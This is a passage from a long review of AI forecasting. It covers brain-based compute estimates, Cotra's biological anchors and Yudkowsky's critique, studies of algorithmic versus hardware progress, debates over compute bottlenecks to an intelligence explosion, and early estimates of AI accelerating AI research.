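The match is weaker evidence than it looks. It assumes a rate of fifty tokens a second, but a model may write many thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or work in a team of copies. Such a model also doesn't do everything a brain does. Running it takes memory capacity and bandwidth as well as arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, 10^12 parameters would fill the memory of 31 gaming cards, and a single card could read even 10^11 parameters only 18 times a second. Data centres reduce the effect of this limit on reading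 speed by serving many users with each reading of the parameters.

Training takes vastly more. Working out how to correct the parameters costs about twice as much as producing the output, so training needs about six operations per parameter for each token instead of two. The network must also read an enormous amount. For a model with 10^12 active parameters and 5 × 10^13 tokens of training text:

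6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP

This would take about 95,000 years at 10^14 FLOP/s, the speed at which the finished model runs. A person who read three or four words a second for sixteen hours a day, from birth to the age of twenty, would read about 1.5 billion words, tens of thousands of times fewer than the model is trained on. The network needs so much text because its parameters start random and each example changes them only slightly. It also lacks the preparation that, in Zador's view, evolution gives a newborn brain.

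GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Companies rarely publish such figures, but outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest training runs have kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the largest of late 2026 would be around 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Moravec partly foresaw this in 1998, when he expected factories to train robots on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor and then copy the results into every robot. The real ratio is far higher. A cluster that finished the 3 × 10^26 FLOP training run in a hundred days would perform about 350,000 times as many operations per second as one copy of the model needs.

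Sandberg expected a hardware overhang only if software was the obstacle, but there can be a large surplus of hardware even if hardware set the pace all along. If training an AI takes much more hardware than running it, the builders can run hundreds of thousands of copies as soon as training ends.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put training at the centre of a forecast in 2020. She asked when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains the calculation, which starts from the brain:

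1. **Running the model.** Carlsmith's estimate for the brain was about 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra allowed ten times as much, 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", the time in which a model takes in as much as a person does in one second. For text, that is three or four words.
2. **Size.** A network that does this much computing would typically have about 3 × 10^14 parameters.
3. **Training.** Larger networks need more examples. Cotra multiplied the number of examples by the length of each one and by the cost of a subjective second. The length is the "horizon", or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. It might be a second for predicting a word and years for running a company.
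4. **Affordability.** She then projected how fast computing would become cheaper, how much more companies would spend, and how much less computing better methods would need.

The horizon was her largest uncertainty, so she used three ranges for it. She added three other ways of guessing the training computation and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What it is based on | Central estimate, FLOP | Weight |
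|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

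The last 10% was for the possibility that all these estimates were much too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP in that time. Cotra raised this to 10^28, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. A low figure would also have implied a good chance that AlphaStar, a 2019 DeepMind program that played the video game *StarCraft II*, used enough computing to transform the world, but AlphaStar had no such effect.

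For evolution she assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each doing as much computing as a roundworm. Over the roughly 2 × 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, a total of 10^41 FLOP is about 5,000 FLOP/s per animal. Some people treat the total as an upper bound, since engineers should be able to search at least as cleverly as evolution. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the total covers the animals' nervous systems but not the world they lived in. Re-running evolution on a computer would require simulating that world too, which could take far more computing resources than storing text.

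To estimate when transformative AI would become affordable, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that every two or three years, better methods would halve the amount of computing needed, and that spending on a single training run would grow quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She estimated an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and gave 2050 as her median.

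### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky thought that no version of this method could work. In an essay written as a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy, he argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the available computing. The amount needed keeps falling as knowledge accumulates, and AI arrives when the amount available reaches the amount needed, which forecasters cannot work out from biology.

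Yudkowsky compared this method to predicting that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain runs on. Nobody would make that prediction, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power only seems reasonable because people know so little about how either turns computation into intelligence.

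Moravec's forecast showed how badly an unforeseen change of method could upset such a calculation. In 1988 programmers mostly wrote a program and then ran it. Hardly anyone expected that training a system would take millions of times as much computing as running it, because networks with many layers could not yet be trained well. Open Philanthropy had since corrected for training, but Yudkowsky expected some later change to make its figures equally irrelevant. He gave mixtures of experts, which developers now use widely, as an example of a method that might reduce the computing needed, although he doubted that it would prove useful.

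Cotra's defenders replied that energy would be a useful guide if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's wattage. AI's abilities had roughly followed the amount of computing in this way, but not power use. They also said Yudkowsky had mistaken the purpose of the calculation. If one expensive route to AI becomes affordable by 2050, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one by then. The forecast therefore gives a likely latest date for AI, which Epoch AI calls a "soft upper bound", without assuming that engineers will take that route.

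This kind of bound holds only if the compute-intensive approach works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Trained networks have since gone well beyond GPT-4. Developers have also changed their training methods, so this progress doesn't test the exact design he had in mind, but it counts against his more general doubt about scaling.

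He also mentioned a rule from the writer Charles Platt that forecasts always put AI thirty years away. Cotra's median in 2020 was thirty years ahead. Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would come within thirty years, though he also said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The rule is a fair warning that forecasters may favor thirty years because it sounds respectable, but it can't show that a particular calculation is wrong.

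### How the anchors look six years later

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. She was close on spending and the price of computing but underestimated how fast methods would improve. She had expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, relying mainly on one paper about image recognition, and had written that she had researched this part least. Later estimates put the figure at about 3. Because of this and longer training runs, "effective" computing, which counts both more hardware and better methods, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

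Cotra's table gives the computing needed with 2020 methods. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP today is equivalent to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP in 2020. That is well above the lifetime anchor and about one-fiftieth of the short-horizon anchor. If effective computing grows 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the short-horizon anchor in 2028 and the medium-horizon anchor around the end of 2030. Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model originally gave 2043, but John Crox got a similar answer of 2030 when he put measured growth rates into it.

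Astral Codex Ten finds it impressive that correcting one or two numbers brings the model into line with current opinion. But this agreement is a weak test, since the same rapid progress shaped both the corrected model and the opinion. Nobody will know whether 10^32 or 10^34 estimated the requirement well until someone trains a transformative model. The evidence so far has tested only the part of the forecast about affordability. In that part, Cotra did well on the supply of computing, which Yudkowsky agreed people could plot, and badly on the improvement of methods, which he thought nobody knew how to plot.

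In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040. Her main reason was that AI might not have to do all of science to transform the world, because automating AI research would speed up everything else. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the year, and soon afterwards she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

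### How much the record can test

The simplest forecast, that human-level AI would appear once a machine matched the brain's speed, has failed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a supercomputer with 10^13 operations per second, and human-level AI with it, by about 2010. He noted in 2004 that several supercomputers had already passed that speed, but nothing like a mind followed. He had argued in 1998 that no one would devote a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitating one person when millions of people were available. He was probably right that AI researchers couldn't get these machines, but accepting his explanation also means that the theory can't be judged by its clearest test, which is whether such machines produced human-level AI.

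Forecasts that assume a looser link between hardware and AI have been more accurate. McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were enough, but decades of work on such machines produced nothing close to general intelligence. Forecasters who thought AI would need brain-like amounts of computing pointed to the early twenty-first century. For example, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the century. AI did become widely useful in the 2020s, about when 10^14 operations per second became cheap.

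That is only one coincidence, however, and the forecasts are not independent, because they extend the same curve of falling prices. Their targets are also vague, since "human-level" can mean holding a conversation, doing any office job or controlling a body, and Moravec allowed twenty years or more between cheap hardware and machines that had the last human skills. The timing could also be right for the wrong reason. The systems of the 2020s were trained on clusters far more powerful than a brain by these estimates, and the price of one brain's worth of computing may have mattered only because it fell along with the price of computing in general.

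### Expectations in late 2026

Most forecasters now rely less on comparisons with the brain than on what AI systems can already do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

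The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a narrower milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from 80,000 Hours, covers a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and AI's continuing difficulty running a business, and gives four reasons why long timelines are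 still possible.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the mathematical results that changed Patel's mind. The question also set a demanding standard, because AI would not meet it if people stayed ahead in even one of these occupations.

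## How much of AI progress came from computing power

Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly because methods improved faster than she expected. Progress in methods is much harder to measure than the price of chips. The simplest way to measure it is to change the software while keeping the hardware fixed.

### New programs on old machines

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke estimated how well Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of the 2010s, would have played on the PCs of the 1990s. hippke ran 10,000 simulated games between Stockfish and opponents that included slowed-down copies of itself and older programs, then worked out which processors would have run it at each speed. With 68 MIPS (million instructions per second), Stockfish played at Garry Kasparov's level, about 2,850 on the Elo rating scale. A 100-megahertz 486, an Intel desktop chip released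 in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS.

Three years later Deep Blue needed 480 special chess processors to beat Kasparov. Moravec rated it at 3 million MIPS, and hippke estimates that a good program needs about 44,000 times less computing. That comparison is rough, because Deep Blue's processors could do little except play chess. When hippke used the leading programs of the time for comparison instead, the gain was a hundred to a thousand times, or about ten years of hardware progress. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish still rated about 3,000 at the speed of an ordinary PC from 1997. McCarthy had said chess programs needed so much calculation only because their designers had missed something, and he seems to have been right about chess.

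The test gave Stockfish as much memory as a modern PC has, which makes the old machines look better than they were. The advantage of modern software also shrank on the slower PCs of the 386 era. hippke expected future programs to gain less than a thousandfold on such machines, because a very slow computer can't do much whatever program it runs. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to play at a rating of 3,000, and some old machines might not be able to run a large network at all. Today's AI systems are also neural networks, so the chess results may overstate how useful old hardware would be for them.

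In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy copied, as closely as he could, a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postcodes. Training took 90 seconds on his laptop, compared with three days on a workstation originally. He then added methods that researchers had developed since, such as shifting the images slightly and switching off random units during training.

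| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 |
| Copy with seven times as much data | 54 |
| Copy with modern methods | 32 |
| Copy with modern methods and more data | 24 |

Modern methods removed about 60% of the copy's mistakes. The improved network ran as fast as the old one but took almost four times as long to train, which would have meant nearly twelve days in 1989. Karpathy couldn't get LeCun's exact images, so he used similar ones. He also watched the test score as he made his changes, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. He then ran out of easy improvements, and thought that going much further would take a larger network and a faster computer.

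Both experiments show that old machines could have done more than people did with them, but they leave out the computing used to find the methods. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes over thousands of games on computers lent by volunteers. Karpathy could try fifty versions of the 1989 network in 75 minutes. The original workstation could have run the better network, but it would have been a poor machine for discovering it, because the same fifty trials would have taken five months.

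Other fields allow a direct comparison of new software with new hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes one for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. Better methods had therefore helped about as much as better hardware over those twenty years. Many other important algorithms, however, have hardly improved at all.

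### Effective computing

No one can easily run a large language model on the computers of 2012, so researchers estimate the contribution of methods statistically. They start from effective computing, the measure that also served to check Cotra's forecast:

effective computing = physical computing × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method gets the same result with half the FLOP, algorithmic efficiency doubles.

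Ho and colleagues estimated how fast this efficiency grew from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They compared how well the models predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Their starting point was a known rule, by which the error falls as a network gets more parameters (N) and more training text (D):

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The formula allows for better methods by making N and D count for more each year, as if a newer network were larger and had read more than it really had. The fit also gave the size of this yearly increase. The computing power needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

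Between 2014 and 2023, by this reckoning, efficiency grew about 22,000-fold and physical computing about a million-fold. That is 14 doublings from better methods and 20 from more computing, so computing accounts for a little under 60% of the doublings. Most of the increase in computing must have come from spending more money, because chips whose performance doubles every two years would improve only 23-fold in nine years.

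Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models and calculated how much each factor contributed to the drop in error from one to the other, averaging over the orders in which the factors could be added. Larger models and more text explained 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better methods explained 5% to 40%. From a 2012 network to GPT-3, for example, the shares were 81% and 19%.

These percentages depend on a convention, because effective computing is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and a product has no single correct division into shares. The two factors are also hard to separate in the data, since companies adopted better methods at the same time as they bought more chips. No model in the collection shows a 22,000-fold gain directly. The study covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and it can't separate the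 effects of better methods from those of better text.

### Ideas that work only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency by experiment. They took a small modern language model and undid its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the computing. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after allowing for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better text, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain.

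They then trained models of different sizes and found that one improvement grew with scale. This was the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern Transformer. To reach a higher one, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

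| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total, measured in doublings, and both help more at larger scales. For a model trained with only 10^16 FLOP, all the progress since 2012 might amount to a factor of twenty, which is less than Moore's law gives in ten years.

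Gains from hardware are hard to separate from gains from ideas. Researchers at Google published the Transformer in 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing because companies trained larger models. The efficiency of each year's best models would rise by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but might not rise at all when measured against a plain Transformer. A good deal of the progress that Ho and colleagues attribute to better methods could therefore have come from hardware. But the extra hardware would have achieved far less if companies had used it to train LSTMs.

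Scale also affects who can recognise a good idea. A researcher with one small machine might try the right design, find it hardly better than the old one and drop it.

The study's main weakness is that Gundlach and colleagues trained networks with no more than 29 million parameters, so their estimate assumes the trends hold over several orders of magnitude they didn't test. A small error in the LSTM's trend would change the figure of 352 considerably. Engineers have also spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, and LSTMs might have done better with the same effort.

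### The revised estimates of 2026

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence again in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Including margins of error, the estimates he reviewed for the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

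Some evidence for fast progress is easy to check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training computing as GPT-3 had five years earlier and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. From these two models alone, Ho estimates that efficiency rose two to five times a year. But a tenfold yearly gain would make a model of late 2024 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although their designs are fairly similar. Ho offers two explanations, better training data and the scale effects that Gundlach and colleagues found. Earlier estimates mostly ignored scale effects. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, assumes that a new method saves the same fraction of computing at every scale.

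Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the second explanation. They took a published way of building models and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using many combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest improved models as much as using 12 times the computing would have, while switching from the oldest way of building models to the newest was equivalent to only 3.7 times. Much of the gain from newer text came from filtering. In 2019 the standard collection held web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while by 2025 engineers had trained programs to pick out the text most useful for training a model.

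Patel and Han think work on models was still useful, mainly because it made larger training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming too slow. Experiments on small models can't show that benefit. Small models may also gain more from carefully filtered text than large ones, which have room for text of mixed quality.

Gains that seem to come from better data can also depend on computing. Companies often train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% of the computing to train. Studies usually count only the computing used to train the small model, so they record the larger model's contribution as an improvement in efficiency.

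### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". A research project lasts a few years, so researchers tend to treat their computing power as fixed and build their own knowledge of the problem into the program. This helps at first, but as computing gets cheaper, a simpler program that can use more of it overtakes theirs.

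Sutton gave four examples. Deep Blue's massive search beat chess programs that relied on human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search and learning by self-play succeeded in Go, where hand-written knowledge had failed. Statistical methods won in speech recognition from the 1970s onwards. In computer vision, trained networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes. He concluded that researchers should stop trying to write down the contents of minds, which are endlessly complex, and build only the methods that can discover them. Lillicrap and Kording made much the same case for studying a network's training recipe instead of its weights.

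If Sutton is right, McCarthy's programme was a mistake, and computing power matters more than understanding. But Sutton advises relying on search and learning without saying which kind of either to use. The LSTM and the Transformer are both general methods that learn from examples and improve with more computing, yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the LSTM would have needed 352 times as much computing to match the Transformer. The computing used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so that difference equals about four years of growth. Search methods in chess also differ in efficiency, since Stockfish and Deep Blue both rely on search but Stockfish needs far less of it.

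Sutton could answer that the Transformer won because it makes better use of extra computing power, as he recommends. But in 2012 nobody knew which designs would do that, and researchers had to invent them and test them on larger machines to find out. His examples are good evidence against writing human knowledge into programs by hand, but weaker evidence that hardware matters more than ideas, because some of the best ideas were ways of using more hardware. People also now supply knowledge through the effort they put into choosing training data.

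### Whether experiments hold researchers back

If researchers find good methods by trying them, progress in methods may depend on computing too. AI companies use a lot of computing for research. By one estimate, only a tenth of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest went into experiments and other training runs.

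Suppose a laboratory with ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a week hires ninety more researchers but buys no more chips. If each advance takes a fixed number of experiments, the new researchers will mostly wait for chips, and researchers and computing are what economists call complements. If the new researchers can plan better and get the same advances from fewer or smaller experiments, the two are substitutes.

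Economists describe the range between these cases with a formula called the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". In a simple form, it gives the speed of research as

speed = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

K is the computing available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour. Both equal 1 today, so today's speed is also 1. The elasticity σ measures how easily one can replace the other. Below 1 they are complements and above 1 they are substitutes. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L.) The table shows what happens if labour grows and computing doesn't:

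| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

Once AI systems can do the work of researchers, a company could have the equivalent of millions of them. If they improved their own software quickly enough, progress might keep accelerating without any new chips. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argued that the need for computing power to run experiments would stop this. Economists have estimated σ, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, at about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If σ is similar for researchers and computing power in AI research, he expected the acceleration to end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

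Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the estimates from manufacturing come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, and that nobody knows whether the formula holds over a factor of a million. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Over longer periods, estimates of σ tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have most of, and AI researchers might reorganise within days. More efficient software would also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson finds it hard to believe that an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could speed up progress only sixfold. He guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1, in which case a bottleneck would appear late, if at all.

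The last of these arguments is mostly intuition. The highest possible speed also depends on the two weights in the formula, which Davidson sets at one half each. If companies spend their money sensibly, the weight on computing should be roughly its share of research spending. One study estimated that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would leave about two thirds for computing. With those weights and a σ of 0.71, the highest possible speed falls from 5.7 to 2.8.

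Davidson responds to the objection that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that better software doesn't provide more of those. Over the past ten years, the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips, so fewer such experiments were possible, yet progress in methods did not slow down. This would be strong evidence against the objection if the measured progress came from a steady supply of new ideas. But Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of it came from training larger Transformers, in which case it could have continued even while a shortage of experiments held back new ideas.

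In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in AI companies. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, and the price and amount of computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys much more computing per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, the two are probably substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

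They then measured computing by the number of near-frontier experiments it would pay for, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results conflict because the largest models have grown so quickly. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper while the largest models become a hundred times bigger. A fixed amount of computing then costs a tenth as much, but a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. This suggests that they were substituting computing for researchers if computing was getting cheaper, but that researchers depended on experiments if experiments were getting more expensive.

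Whether software alone could produce runaway progress depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If it is above 1, runaway progress requires only that new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. Erdil and two colleagues considered that possible in 2024, though their evidence was mixed. If σ is below 1, runaway progress requires ideas to become easier to find as methods improve, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

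Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which makes the second result especially fragile. Still, larger experiments are sometimes more informative. A researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 has described many improvements that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale.

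Davidson and Ho disagree more about the arguments than about the likely outcome. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective computing 100,000-fold within a year. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives about 15%.

### AI systems as researchers

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough research for economists to look for signs of such an acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collected the available figures. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a group that tests AI systems, thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. Another report found that engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people often misjudge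 their own productivity, but all the figures have been rising.

The AI systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program more efficient, but they often fail at complicated debugging. Such uneven help can produce a spurt of progress that soon ends. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total computing falls only to 50.5% of what it was, and further work on the same part will save almost nothing.

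Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Their estimate has three parts:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort should eventually yield about 1% more efficiency.
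2. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
3. One extra point on the index must therefore raise the productivity of research by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%, to lead to another full point.

Since coding agents appeared, the actual figure has been around 9%. By this estimate, AI is speeding up AI research, but not yet enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and note that the feedback has been getting stronger.

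The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration depends on how fast methods improve. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still only triples, each unit of effort achieves about twice as much. The threshold then drops from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% already observed. But if much of the measured gain comes from larger training runs, research effort contributed less and the threshold should be higher than 15%. It is therefore uncertain whether self-sustaining acceleration has already begun, because it is uncertain what drove past progress.

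Most models of how AI could speed up its own progress are also incomplete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does more research with each chip from AI that takes over tasks only people could do, but leaves bottlenecks in computing to later work. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated a chance of about 60% that, once AI research was fully automated, better software would compress more than three years of progress into one. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow an acceleration without stopping it.

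AI systems that do research need chips, just as experiments do. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chip can't run an AI researcher and an experiment at once, so companies will have to divide their computing between the two. If AI systems take over most of the thinking, a company's hardware will limit both how many researchers and how many experiments it can run, however good its ideas are.
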